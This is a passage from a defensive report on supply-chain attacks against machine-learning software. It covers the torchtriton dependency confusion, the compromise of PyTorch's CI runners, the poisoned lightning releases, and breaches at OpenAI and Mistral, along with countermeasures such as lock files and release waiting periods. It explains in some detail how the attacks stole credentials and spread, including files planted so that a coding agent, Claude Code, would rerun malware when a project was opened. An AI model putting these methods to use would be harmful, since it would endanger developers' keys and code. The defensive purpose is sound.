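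Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season* reports 2,386 downloads of the impostor package. SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* reports "more than 2,300" and credits the news site BleepingComputer, so the two figures probably come from the same count. Nobody has published a count of the people who lost data, but the number could be much lower than the number of downloads, because some downloads would have come from automated systems and some users never imported triton.

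### What PyTorch did next

PyTorch learned of the impostor package at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December. A user on its forum found that the project had removed torchtriton from its requirements by 22:49 that evening. PyTorch renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI so nobody else could take it. It also withdrew every nightly build that required torchtriton, and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the name.

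PyTorch told affected users to uninstall torch, torchtriton and two related packages, then empty pip's cache. Otherwise, pip could later have reinstalled the malicious torchtriton from the cache without contacting PyPI. PyTorch also published the malicious file's hash and a short command that looked for the file in the triton folder. These steps could not recover stolen data, so users also had to replace their keys, which a thief could still use long after the malware was removed.

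### Whether the uploader was a researcher

The uploader claimed to be doing security research, and wrote on the fake package's PyPI page that it was not the real torchtriton and was there to discover dependency confusion. In a 1 January statement quoted by SC Media, the uploader apologised and said they had deleted all the data. They also said they had reported the weakness to Facebook on 29 December, offered to transfer the package, and sent reports to other affected companies.

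Some of this is plausible. A thief has little reason to label a package as fake, and Yotam Perkal of the security company Rezilion accepted that the uploader had reported the problem before it became public. PyTorch says it first heard of the problem on 30 December, which is consistent with the claim. By then PyTorch had moved from Facebook's parent company to the Linux Foundation, so a report sent to Facebook over the holidays might not have reached the PyTorch team for days.

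The malware itself is the main evidence against the uploader. According to a notice on the domain that received the data, the program collected only information about the machine, such as its name and current folder, but it also took SSH keys and the contents of files. The uploader explained that in earlier research they had often been unable to identify the victim from a machine's name and folder. That might justify reading the Git settings, which usually contain the user's name and email address, but private keys would not have helped much. Tzachi Zornstain of the security company Checkmarx said it was unacceptable for a researcher to take them. In the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, the person answering users' questions advised against trusting the notice on PyPI.

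The uploader may well have been a careless researcher, but affected users could not confirm that the data had been deleted, so they had to treat their keys as stolen.

### A weakness that was already public

The security researcher Alex Birsan described dependency confusion in February 2021, 22 months before the PyTorch incident. Schneier (2021), in *Dependency Confusion*, relayed Birsan's account of using it to get code into companies' private software.

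The method worked with the standard package tools for JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Birsan reached the systems of more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and Tesla, according to CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack*. The companies paid over $130,000 in rewards. Willison (2021) warned Python developers in *10th February 2021* that pip, when used with the "--extra-index-url" option, would install whichever package had the highest version number.

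PyTorch was an easier target than most of those companies. An outsider has to discover the names of a company's private packages, but anyone could find torchtriton on PyTorch's public index. The attacker then only had to notice that nobody had registered the name on PyPI.

### What pip and uv do today

pip still pools its indexes. The newer installer uv, made by the company Astral, checks them in order and stops at the first one that has the package, as Astral's *Package indexes* explains. It names the torchtriton attack as a reason for this choice.

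| | pip | uv |
|---|---|---|
| Two indexes have the same package name | Takes the best version from either | Takes a version from the first index only |
| Rank of PyPI by default | Equal to any added index | Below any added index |
| Result for torchtriton with the command above | The impostor | PyTorch's package |
| Lock files | Experimental | Standard |
| Typical problem | An outsider's package can win | An installation can fail although a suitable version exists |

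uv came out after the attack, so the result for torchtriton shows what its present rules would have done. The last row matters in practice, because people who hit an error tend to look for a setting that removes it. Arampatzis, in *uv*, a guide to installing PyTorch, gives an example in which a project needs numpy 2.4.4 or later. PyTorch's index also carries numpy, but only up to 2.4.3. uv finds numpy there, refuses to look further and stops with an error, although PyPI has the newer version. The guide tells readers to switch on a mode called "unsafe-best-match", which makes uv choose much as pip does and brings back the risk of dependency confusion. Demand for such modes was high enough that uv's developers added them soon after making the safer rule the default.

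uv's protection also depends on the first index actually having the package. If PyTorch had temporarily removed torchtriton from its index, uv would have gone on to PyPI and found the impostor. And the rule gives whoever runs the first index control over every name on it, so a company that adds PyTorch's index also trusts PyTorch to supply numpy.

pip may move in the same direction. In April 2026 one of its maintainers, Paul Moore, wrote that pip planned to let users rank their indexes. The highlights of pip 26.2, in its *Announcement*, are about other matters, such as network errors and proxies.

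Many users can avoid the problem by not adding a second index. According to Astral's guide to using uv with PyTorch, PyPI now supplies stable Linux versions of torch with GPU support. A team that uses one of these can remove PyTorch's index from its settings, unless it needs a build for a different CUDA version.

### Defences for a company, and their costs

A company can run its own package server and make it the only source for every machine. The server holds the company's private packages and supplies public ones from a copy of PyPI. It must forward a request to PyPI only when it has no private package of that name. If it merged the two sources as pip does, it could still supply a public package in place of the private one with the same name.

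In *Dependency notation including the index URL*, another thread on the Python forum, a developer describes using such a server, devpi, at work for more than five years. The company discovered that a public project had taken the name of one of its private packages some time earlier, without causing trouble. An attacker who took the same name would also have failed.

Somebody has to run a private package server, and if it fails, nobody can install anything. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who recommended devpi to SC Media after the PyTorch attack, conceded that it takes a lot of effort and works only if every developer's machine is configured correctly. A company can deal with misconfigured machines by blocking direct access to public indexes from its network. The server also doesn't make public packages safe. If it had copied LiteLLM 1.82.8 from PyPI on 24 March 2026, it would have served the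 malware to every machine that requested that version, unless the company also delayed new releases.

**Rules for each package.** uv lets a project assign a package to one index. The project can also mark an index as "explicit", so that uv takes only the packages assigned to that index from it. This solves the numpy problem without the unsafe mode, since numpy then comes from PyPI and only torch comes from PyTorch's index.

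The rules have to cover indirect dependencies too. Suppose a team had used this arrangement in December 2022 and assigned only torch to PyTorch's index. uv would have looked for torchtriton on PyPI. Before 25 December it would have found nothing and reported an error, and the team would presumably have added the missing rule. From 25 December it would have found the impostor package and installed it without an error. A team that sets up such rules should therefore list every package it expects from the second index, then check the lock file to see where each one came from. Every project needs its own rules, and one developer on the Python forum complains that this is a lot of "fiddly configuration" for users to get right.

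PyTorch fixed this by registering its package name on PyPI before anyone else could. NVIDIA does the same for its CUDA packages. Unlike the other measures, this protects users who have never heard of dependency confusion.

If a placeholder package is empty, a user who forgets to add the right index will get an installation that seems to work but has nothing in it. Developers on the Python forum suggest making the placeholder fail with a helpful message, or marking its only version as withdrawn so that installers normally skip it. Deleting the placeholder would release the name. PyPI generally disapproves of placeholders, although it makes exceptions, so a company with hundreds of private packages can't count on reserving all their names. Reserving them would also make the company's internal package names public. The account that owns the placeholders also becomes worth stealing, because a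 thief could use it to upload a higher version of each one.

When a lock file includes hashes, pip removes files with the wrong hash before it compares versions, so an impostor package can't win by having a higher version number. A lock file with hashes made before Christmas would have fully protected a user of the nightly builds, but one made on 27 December would have recorded the impostor's hash instead.

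Nightly builds make this worse, because their users want a new version every few days and have to make a new lock file each time. Each new file is only as safe as the rules used to choose an index when it is made. Sarahan recommends that lock files also record the index each package came from. A reviewer would then have seen torchtriton's source change from PyTorch's index to PyPI, which is much easier to notice than a changed hash.

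Lock files are also long, so reviewers should concentrate on the lines that changed. Willison (2026), in *28th April 2026*, ran pip's new lock command on two packages and got a 519-line file. pip has been able to check hashes for years, but it could not install from the standard lock file format until version 26.1, according to PyPA's *Announcement*. InfoQ (2026) reports that this feature is experimental and that pip's developers may change or remove it without notice. A company that wants to rely on lock files now is better off with uv, or with pip's older hash checks.

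PEP 708, an industry-wide standard, would have protected users by default. If an installer found the same package name on two indexes, it would have stopped with an error unless the indexes declared that both packages belonged to the same project. A user of PyTorch's nightly builds would have seen an error on 25 December instead of installing the impostor package. An attacker could still have blocked installations by registering a duplicate name, but could not have run any code.

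The standard depended on indexes, installers and package owners acting together, which they didn't do. Python's packaging community accepted it provisionally in 2023, and PyPI added its part in 2024, but the developer who had started on pip's part ran out of time. Moore's *Proposal* (2026), posted to the Python forum that April, pointed out that after nearly three years neither pip nor uv supported the standard, and that he knew of no index besides PyPI that did. A PyPI administrator then counted how package owners had used the new field. Of 880 entries, only 13 pointed to another index, and seven of those came from one person. Most of the other 867 just linked to the project's source code.

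One participant suggested adding the standard to NVIDIA's index to break the deadlock, but Moore didn't think people should need a threat of rejection to act. He formally rejected PEP 708 later that month. He had also argued that it was holding up other work, because people could object to any new idea by asking why nobody had implemented the old one. Moore prefers ranking indexes because it needs less cooperation, but each user must then put the indexes in a safe order.

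For a company that trains models, the most reliable combination is a single internal server and lock files made from it. The server restricts where packages can come from, and the hashes in the lock files make sure that every machine gets the same files. A small research group without anyone to run a server can get much of the benefit by using uv, marking PyTorch's index as explicit, and reviewing changes to the lock file before accepting them.

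### When to use a nightly build, and when to build torch

AI developers use nightly builds mainly to get features or fixes that the stable version doesn't have yet. In December 2022, the feature they wanted was the new compiler in PyTorch 2.0, which came out in March 2023. Others test their own software against the next version to report problems before its release.

A nightly build is reasonable for a short test, preferably on a machine with no valuable keys, but not for a long training run. Each build contains changes that have had little use outside the project, and it comes from an index that the company doesn't control. A team may also be unable to install the same build again, as happened when PyTorch withdrew its affected nightlies.

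If a company needs one fix, it can add the fix to the source code of the last stable release and build that. If it needs a larger unreleased feature for weeks or months, it can choose one commit from the main branch, review what has changed since the last release, and build torch from that commit. Either way, the company knows which source code its build came from and can choose when to update.

Building torch from source would not have been enough to prevent the 2022 attack, because the malicious code was in a dependency, torchtriton. An engineer who compiled torch but let pip fetch its dependencies from both indexes could still have installed the malicious package. The company also has to build Triton or take it from a source it has locked.

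### The weakness in PyTorch's build machines

A company that builds its own copy of torch also depends less on PyTorch's build machines. In the summer of 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan broke into some of these machines to demonstrate the problem, then reported it. They published an account in January 2024.

PyTorch ran some of its automated tests on its own machines instead of GitHub's. By default, GitHub required a maintainer's approval to run code from first-time contributors, but not from anyone who had contributed before. Willison (2024) explains in *14th January 2024* that researchers became contributors by fixing a typo. They could then submit another change and run its code on PyTorch's machines without anyone's approval.

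The second weakness was that PyTorch did not wipe these machines after each job, which SecurityWeek notes could let an intruder keep access after the first job ended. Stawinski and Khan waited for more privileged jobs to run on the same machines and collected the credentials those jobs used. The credentials gave them access to more than 93 of PyTorch's repositories, including private ones, and to the storage that held its releases. As proof, they added Stawinski's name to the title of a release. They could have replaced the files people download. They believed they could also have put code into the main branch by using one automated account to propose a change and another to approve it.

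This access would have been far more useful than the torchtriton name to anyone seeking a lasting foothold. The fake package reached a couple of thousand installations of an unreleased version, and PyTorch removed it within hours of hearing about it. Malicious code in an official release could have reached PyTorch's ordinary users under a genuine name and from the expected index, so no defence against dependency confusion would have stopped it. Stawinski believed that he and Khan had gained this access before any real attacker. But they were able to delete the logs of their own activity, so the lack of traces from anyone else is only weak evidence that they were first.

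The researchers reported the problem on 9 August 2023 to Meta, Facebook's parent company, which ran PyTorch's reward programme. Meta replied in October that it considered the issue mitigated, but the researchers disagreed. In December, Meta gave them more detail about the fixes and paid them $5,500, including a supplement for the delay. Another researcher had shown earlier that year that an outsider could run code on one of PyTorch's machines, so the project had received a warning.

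Stawinski and Khan recommended requiring approval for code from every outside contributor and using machines that are wiped after each job. PyTorch added several other restrictions instead of requiring approval each time. That choice is understandable for a project with thousands of contributors, since maintainers who must approve every test run may start to do it without looking. Willison described the attack as "now handled", but Stawinski wrote that he had not studied the new arrangement closely enough to judge it. A company that uses PyTorch's official files still has to trust those restrictions or compile torch on its own machines.

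## Deciding how soon to install a new release

A company that downloads genuine packages from the right index still has to decide when to install each new version. Installing it immediately fixes known flaws, but also brings in any planted code before anyone has had time to find it. If the company waits, someone else may find the planted code first, but attackers can meanwhile exploit flaws that the new version fixes.

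A waiting period, which some tools call a cooldown, makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age. It matters only when a version changes. A lock file keeps a project on its old versions until someone updates the file, and the waiting period then limits which newer versions the installer can choose.

### The PyTorch Lightning compromise

PyTorch Lightning is a framework that handles the repetitive parts of a PyTorch training script, such as the training loop. Its PyPI package, lightning, had about 311,000 downloads a day in April 2026, according to Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026).

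On 30 April 2026 someone uploaded two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, to PyPI. The last clean version, 2.6.1, was three months old, and users were expecting the next one. The project had tagged 2.6.2 in its repository on 19 March, but the publishing step had failed, and on 20 April somebody had asked why the version was missing from PyPI. The malicious 2.6.2 therefore looked like the delayed release.

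The malicious code ran when a program imported lightning, which training scripts using the framework normally do in their first few lines. It started a background process that downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to run an 11-megabyte file of deliberately scrambled code. The user saw training begin as usual. Version 2.6.3 contained the same malware but removed the downloader's progress messages. Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, takes this quick revision as a sign that a person was at work, not a fully automatic worm.

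The malware looked for credentials in more than 80 file locations and copied all the environment variables, according to Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026). If it found keys for Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, it used them to read the passwords and keys that the victim stored there. On GitHub's Linux build machines, it also took secrets directly from the memory of the program running the build.

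It skipped files over 5 megabytes, so it would have missed the weights of any large model. But Prabhu (2026) points out in *lightning* that machines that run lightning often hold credentials for GPU clusters and for Hugging Face, a site where companies store models. A thief could use those credentials to steal the weights later.

The malware was also designed to spread. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of the victim's packages. If it found a GitHub token, it added files to the victim's repositories, and those files ran the malware again whenever a developer opened the project in the VS Code editor or Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Uninstalling lightning did not remove those files.

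The upload and quarantine times below come from *Popular lightning PyPI Package Backdoored in Latest Shai-Hulud Wave* (Plate, 2026), and the GitHub times come from Snyk. The project uses its pl-ghost account for automated jobs.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:40 | pl-ghost creates and deletes a randomly named branch in another Lightning repository |
| 12:45 | Version 2.6.2 appears on PyPI |
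| 12:50 | The security company Endor Labs flags it as malicious |
| 12:52 | Version 2.6.3 appears |
| 13:13 | A user posts the first warning on the project's GitHub page |
| 13:27 | pl-ghost closes the warning |
| 14:08 | pl-ghost closes a fourth warning |
| 14:11 | A maintainer replies that the team is investigating |
| About 15:00 | PyPI quarantines the package |

Some reports give 18 minutes to detection and 42 minutes to quarantine. According to Hopper's *Lightning Got Owned* (2026), Socket, another security company, took 18 minutes to flag both versions. Endor Labs took only five. The 42 minutes is harder to support, because Plate's times put the quarantine about two and a quarter hours after the first upload. The project's advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces, gives no times of day, so it doesn't settle the question. The sources also differ on the time between the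 two uploads, which is 13 minutes in Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* and seven in Plate's account.

Fast detection protected only people whose tools blocked the package when a scanner flagged it. Everyone else could install it until PyPI acted. People normally download lightning about 9,000 times in 42 minutes and about 29,000 times in two and a quarter hours, although many of those downloads would have been of older versions.

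Nobody has published a count of victims. SecurityWeek's *1,800 Hit in Mini Shai-Hulud Attack on SAP, Lightning, Intercom* reports more than 1,800 GitHub repositories of stolen credentials, but that figure covers a campaign that began the day before with packages from the software company SAP. SANS Internet Storm Center's *TeamPCP Weekly Analysis* (2026) counts about 1,200 after the SAP attack, which leaves roughly 600 for everything that followed. At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, an installation pulled in the infected lightning as a dependency, and the attacker then published malicious versions of Intercom's own packages. Paganini's *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw activity on only a small number of devices, but Microsoft could see only the machines that report to it.

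### How the malicious versions reached PyPI

The attacker probably used a stolen publishing token. Lightning's build system published packages with a long-lived PyPI token, and anyone with a copy could have uploaded a release from any computer. Snyk found no tag and no build job for version 2.6.3. Costa found that the malicious files came from a machine running Python 3.14.3, whereas the January release came from one running 3.9.25. The build system normally publishes lightning and two sister packages within five seconds of each other, but this time only lightning appeared. Someone who controlled the build system would probably have released all three.

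This evidence doesn't show how the attacker got the token, which could have come from a maintainer's computer or account, or from a leak. The behaviour of pl-ghost suggests that the attacker also had a GitHub credential. Lightning AI, the company behind the framework, was still investigating the cause when it last updated its advisory on 12 May.

Researchers also disagree about who carried out the attack. Snyk reports that the security company Wiz blames TeamPCP, a group linked to several of the year's other attacks, because the malware contained the same encryption key. Socket thinks a different group copied the method.

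### How long planted code stays available

An exposure window is the time between the publication of planted code and its removal or public disclosure. The table shows what would have happened to a company that always installed the newest version its waiting period allowed.

| Attack | Exposure window | One-day wait | Seven-day wait | Thirty-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lightning, April 2026 | 42 minutes to about 2¼ hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
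| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 2 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Axios, March 2026 | 2 hours 54 minutes | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| mistralai, May 2026 | Less than a day | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Exposed for 4 days | Avoided | Avoided |
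| XZ Utils 5.6.0, February 2024 | 34 days | Exposed for 33 days | Exposed for 27 days | Exposed for 4 days |

The figures for telnyx and for LiteLLM in March come from PyPI. The October figure for LiteLLM 1.107.0 comes from *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

Waiting one day would have avoided six of the eight attacks in the table, and waiting seven days would also have avoided torchtriton. Waiting thirty days would have avoided no others, and it would delay every ordinary fix by another 23 days.

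The XZ Utils backdoor went undetected for longer than all three waiting periods. Under a thirty-day rule, version 5.6.0 became eligible on 25 March 2024, four days before Freund's public warning. A 35-day rule would have been long enough, but only because Freund happened to investigate his slow logins when he did. If he had investigated later, the company might have needed to wait a year.

Most Linux servers escaped the XZ backdoor because their distributions wait much longer to adopt new releases. A stable Linux distribution typically keeps the same version of a library for years, and its maintainers copy security fixes into that version, so users get the fixes without the other changes in a new release. Few Python projects do the same for their old versions, so a company that wants a fix usually has to accept the other changes too.

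The table includes only discovered attacks, so it can't show what share of all attacks a waiting period would stop. Short windows are also typical of attackers like those who took over LiteLLM and lightning, who wanted to steal as many passwords as possible before anyone noticed. The XZ attacker, by contrast, built something meant to stay hidden. A seven-day rule therefore protects well against quick theft but poorly against a patient attacker who wants lasting access.

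How often a company updates also affects its risk. Suppose a team has no waiting period but updates its packages once a week, at a random time. Its chance of updating during a given 2.5-hour window is 2.5 ÷ 168, or about 1.5%. A build system that fetches the newest version every hour is certain to update during that window. A waiting period therefore helps most on automated systems, which often hold publishing credentials as well.

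### How to set a waiting period

All four of the common installers for Python and JavaScript can apply a waiting period.

| Installer | Setting | How to write it | How to make an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | uploaded-prior-to | A date, or a period such as P3D for three days | Change the setting for one command |
| uv | exclude-newer | A date or a period | Set a different limit for a named package |
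| npm | min-release-age | A number of days | Change the setting for one command |
| pnpm | minimumReleaseAge | A number of minutes | List the exempt packages |

npm counts the waiting period in days and pnpm counts it in minutes, so an engineer who copies the number 7 from npm's settings into pnpm's gets seven minutes instead of a week, which is 10,080 in pnpm. An engineer who sets a fixed cutoff date has to keep moving it forward, or the machine will stop receiving new versions. pip 26.0 accepted only fixed dates, and PyPI announced that version 26.1 would accept waiting periods.

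PyPI recommends setting the rule for a whole machine so that it applies to every installation, including those that a developer starts without thinking about security. This works only on machines that have the setting, and OpenAI was still rolling out waiting periods when one attack reached it, as the next section describes. A company with its own package server can apply the rule there instead, so even a laptop with the wrong settings receives only older releases.

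These settings work only if the index publishes each file's upload time, which PyPI does and some smaller indexes don't. They also don't cover anything that arrives by another route, such as an editor plugin or a GitHub action. A rule based on the age of a version number would also have accepted the moved tags in the Trivy attack. Pinning the action to an exact commit prevents this.

Lock files and waiting periods work best together. As Hopper notes, a project locked to lightning 2.6.1 would not have received the malicious versions. But a developer who refreshed the lock file that afternoon would have locked the project to one of them. With a seven-day waiting period, the refresh would have kept 2.6.1.

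### Letting urgent fixes through

A waiting period without exceptions delays security fixes. If a package has four security releases a year, a seven-day wait leaves the company exposed to published flaws in that package alone for 28 extra days a year. The two most common update bots, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore skip the waiting period by default for updates that fix known security flaws.

An attacker may try to exploit this exception by presenting malicious code as an urgent fix, much as strangers pressed Debian to adopt XZ 5.6.1. A company should therefore base an exception on an advisory in a vulnerability database that the project's maintainers don't control. Release notes aren't enough, since anyone who can publish a malicious release can also write its notes.

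A careful exception could go like this.

1. Confirm that an independent advisory names the flaw and the version that fixes it.
2. Check whether the company uses the affected code, and whether an outsider could reach it. If not, the fix can wait with the rest.
3. Compare the new release with its public source, as for any release that enters the training stack.
4. Exempt that one version of that one package, and leave the general rule on.

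It is easy to get the last step wrong. PyPI's example for pip sets the waiting period to zero for one command and names an exact version of the package. But the setting applies to everything that the command installs, so pip may also fetch a brand-new release of some indirect dependency. Adding "--no-deps" limits the command to the package itself:

```
python -m pip install --no-deps --uploaded-prior-to=P0D somepackage==1.2.3
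```

If the fixed version needs a newer dependency, the engineer can examine that one separately.

### Who finds planted code if everyone waits

One objection to waiting periods is that they depend on other people installing new releases right away. If every company waited a week, nobody would run a new release during that week, and any malware in it might go unnoticed until everyone installed it on the eighth day.

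The LiteLLM malware of March and the XZ backdoor were both discovered on machines running them. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload.

But many attacks can be discovered without users installing the release. Security companies download and scan new releases as they appear. Endor Labs and Socket both flagged lightning before the first user posted a warning on GitHub, 28 minutes after the upload. In the telnyx attack, reports from people whose judgement PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine. A company that waits to install a new release doesn't make attacks like these harder to detect.

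Scanners are less likely to find carefully hidden malware. The lightning malware was crude, with an enormous scrambled file and a download from outside PyPI, both of which a program can easily spot. The XZ backdoor had neither. If everyone had waited a month before installing XZ 5.6.0, Freund would probably have noticed his slow logins a month later. The objection is therefore right about the most dangerous attacks, but a waiting period does little against them anyway.

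Many people will keep installing new releases immediately, because they need a feature or have never changed the default settings. A large AI company doesn't have to rely on them to discover problems. During the waiting period, it can run each important release on an isolated machine with fake credentials, watch what the release tries to read and where it tries to connect, and compare its files with the source. Publishing the findings would help smaller companies too.

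### Whether AI leaves enough time to wait

When a project publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks. AI models now do much of it quickly, and according to a SecurityWeek headline, the time to exploit a flaw is shrinking to hours. A seven-day wait may therefore seem far too long.

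Exempting security fixes from the delay solves most of this problem, since a fix with a public advisory doesn't have to wait. It doesn't help with fixes published without an advisory, either because nobody realised the bug was dangerous or because the maintainers wanted to give users time to update. An attacker can use a model to read every change to a popular package and pick out the ones that look like security fixes, while the company's update tool treats the release as ordinary and holds it back for a week. The company could use a model the same way and install the important fixes sooner.

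The danger of a late fix also depends on where the software runs. To exploit a flaw in a package, an attacker usually has to get some input to it, such as a web request or a file. Planted code runs as soon as a program imports it, without any such input. A training job that reads only the company's own data, on machines that outsiders can't contact, would still run planted code but gives an attacker few ways to use an ordinary flaw, so its operators can wait to install a new release. Waiting is riskier for a LiteLLM server that accepts requests from the internet, because anyone can send it an attack on the day a flaw becomes public.

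A single waiting period therefore won't suit every system in a company. Published advice ranges from 24–72 hours (Plate) to seven days (Hopper).

| System | Reasonable waiting period | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Service that outsiders can reach | One to three days | Same day, after a quick check |
| Engineers' machines and build systems | Seven days | Within a day or two |
| Isolated training cluster | Seven days or more | At the next planned update, unless the flaw is reachable |
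| System libraries with high privileges | Whatever a stable Linux distribution provides | From the distribution |

These periods are judgements based on the short exposure windows above, and they will need to change if attackers adapt. An attacker who expects a seven-day rule can write malware that does nothing for eight days. Anyone who only watches the new release run during that week would miss it, but a scanner that reads the code could still find it. The delay would also leave the malware open to public inspection for more than a week before it stole any passwords.

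## Limiting what planted code can reach inside an AI company

Some planted code will get past every release check and waiting period and run on whichever machine installs it first. The harm it does depends on the credentials on that machine and the systems the machine can contact. In spring 2026, malicious packages ran on machines at OpenAI and at Mistral, the French AI company, and both companies have disclosed some of what the attackers reached.

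### Four places where the code may start

The table shows common arrangements. Some companies have stricter ones.

| First machine | Credentials | Source code | Network routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's laptop | SSH keys, GitHub and cloud tokens, open browser sessions | Every repository the engineer can open | The internet and much of the internal network |
| Build machine | Publishing tokens, signing keys, deployment keys | The project it builds, sometimes others | The internet, package indexes, release systems |
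| Research cluster | Keys for shared storage and for model-hosting sites | Experiments, often including colleagues' | Other machines in the cluster, often the internet |
| Training job | Keys for the dataset and for saved copies of the model | The training code | Fast links to other GPUs and to storage |

The engineer's laptop may be the best place for an attacker to start, even though it holds no frontier model, because the engineer uses it to log in to everything else. Malware there can copy the engineer's token for the research cluster, enter the cluster as that engineer, and look for storage keys. RAND's 2024 report on model weights describes a similar attack on the password manager LastPass. The attackers exploited a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's password, and used it to reach sensitive company material.

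A single compromised tool on a developer's machine can expose a great deal of code. In May 2026, a poisoned version of Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, let attackers copy private repositories belonging to GitHub, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026). Notebookcheck (2026) puts the number at roughly 3,800 and reports that the extension was itself compromised as a result of the TanStack attack.

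Forgotten files are often the danger on a research cluster. RAND warns that researchers may make temporary copies of a model's weights and that training leaves behind old checkpoints (saved copies), and that the security team may not know about these files. A training job also has the weights in memory, even if it holds few credentials.

### OpenAI's two incidents

On 31 March 2026, an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, the library whose maintainer had been deceived by a staged video meeting. Signing an app attaches cryptographic proof of who made it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas. It also had access to the material for notarization, the check Apple runs on apps before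 macOS will open them normally.

OpenAI concluded from the timing of the malware's execution and the job's loading of the certificate that the malware probably didn't get the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until 8 May to update their apps. A thief could have used the old certificate to sign malware as OpenAI, but macOS would have blocked such an app by default because OpenAI had stopped new notarizations under that certificate.

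OpenAI blamed two settings. The workflow used a floating tag, like those the Trivy attacker moved, instead of a fixed commit, and it set no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have kept out the malicious Axios version.

OpenAI started to add such controls across the company, but the next attack came six weeks later. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware from the poisoned TanStack packages ran on two employees' devices. The malware took a limited number of credentials from some of the internal code repositories those employees could open.

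Those repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on macOS, Windows, iOS and, according to the statement's Q&A, Android. OpenAI therefore had to replace its Mac certificate for the second time in two months. It also isolated the affected systems, changed all the credentials in the repositories and temporarily restricted code deployment.

The two devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The minimum release age setting plausibly would have, since an outside researcher reported the TanStack packages within half an hour. OpenAI was also introducing software that checks package provenance, but it might not have helped because the malicious packages had valid attestations.

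| | March: Axios | May: TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code ran | A workflow that signed Mac apps | Two employees' devices |
| What it could reach | The Mac signing certificate and notarization material | Some internal repositories, including signing certificates |
| What OpenAI says it took | Probably nothing | A limited number of credentials |
| What OpenAI says it did not affect | User data, passwords, API keys, intellectual property, published software | The same, and production systems |

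These are OpenAI's own accounts, although it hired an outside forensics firm for both investigations. It says it confirmed that the attackers took only credentials from the repositories. It makes the weaker claim that it had found no misuse of those credentials by 13 May, two days after the attack. Neither statement mentions model weights or training clusters by name, but "intellectual property" would normally include weights and training code.

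### The Mistral breach

At Mistral, the TanStack worm also spread into the company's own products. Within four hours of the first malicious TanStack release, infected versions of Mistral's JavaScript packages appeared on npm, and an infected Python package followed on PyPI. Mistral (2026) explains in its advisory that the npm versions could not run their malicious code because they referred to a file that didn't exist. The Python version worked on Linux. When a program imported it, it downloaded transformers.pyz, a name close to that of a popular machine-learning library, and searched for credentials. It was available on PyPI for about three hours.

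A few days later, someone using the name TeamPCP offered to sell what they said was Mistral's internal source code. Descriptions of the breach then differed.

| Date | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12–14 May | Mistral's advisory | One developer's device was involved, with no impact on "global infrastructure" |
| Days after the attack | TeamPCP | It has about 450 repositories, or 5 gigabytes, including code for training, fine-tuning and running models |
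| Later | Mistral's press statement | Attackers compromised a codebase management system, but the data was not from the core repositories |
| 17 September | A forum seller | Mistral's source code is for sale |
| By 18 September | Mistral | Nobody has broken into its systems |

The attackers almost certainly obtained some internal code. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* quotes a statement in which Mistral confirmed that its code system was compromised and denied only that the data came from its core repositories. Mistral also said that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments. Its advisory, last updated on 14 May, doesn't mention stolen code, so a customer who read only the advisory would have underestimated the breach.

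The figure of 450 repositories comes from the sellers. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no samples or technical proof in the post, although names such as "mistral-finetune-internal" looked plausible. Another listed name, "xformers", matches a public library from Meta, so some of the 450 may be copies of open-source projects. Mistral's statement doesn't show whether the rest includes training code, because Mistral didn't define "core" and a company can keep training code outside the environments where it runs experiments.

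The 5-gigabyte archive can't have contained a frontier model, because it would hold only 10 billion weights even if they were compressed to four bits each. The sellers asked for $25,000 and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week. That is a very low price for a company's training methods, so the code may have been less valuable than they suggested, or they may have wanted quick money.

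The September offer was probably a resale. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports the new post and Mistral's denial of any intrusion, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) notes that the code on sale looked a lot like May's. The denial could still be true, since a thief can resell old code without breaking in again. Australian police had arrested two alleged leading members of TeamPCP on 26 August, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). If the September code was genuine, somebody else still had a copy three weeks later, and Mistral cannot revoke that copy as it could a stolen password.

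Both companies' breaches began with packages that are unrelated to training and would not normally appear on a list of a training run's imports. The packages still gave access to internal repositories because engineers and build machines used them.

### Whether planted code has reached weights

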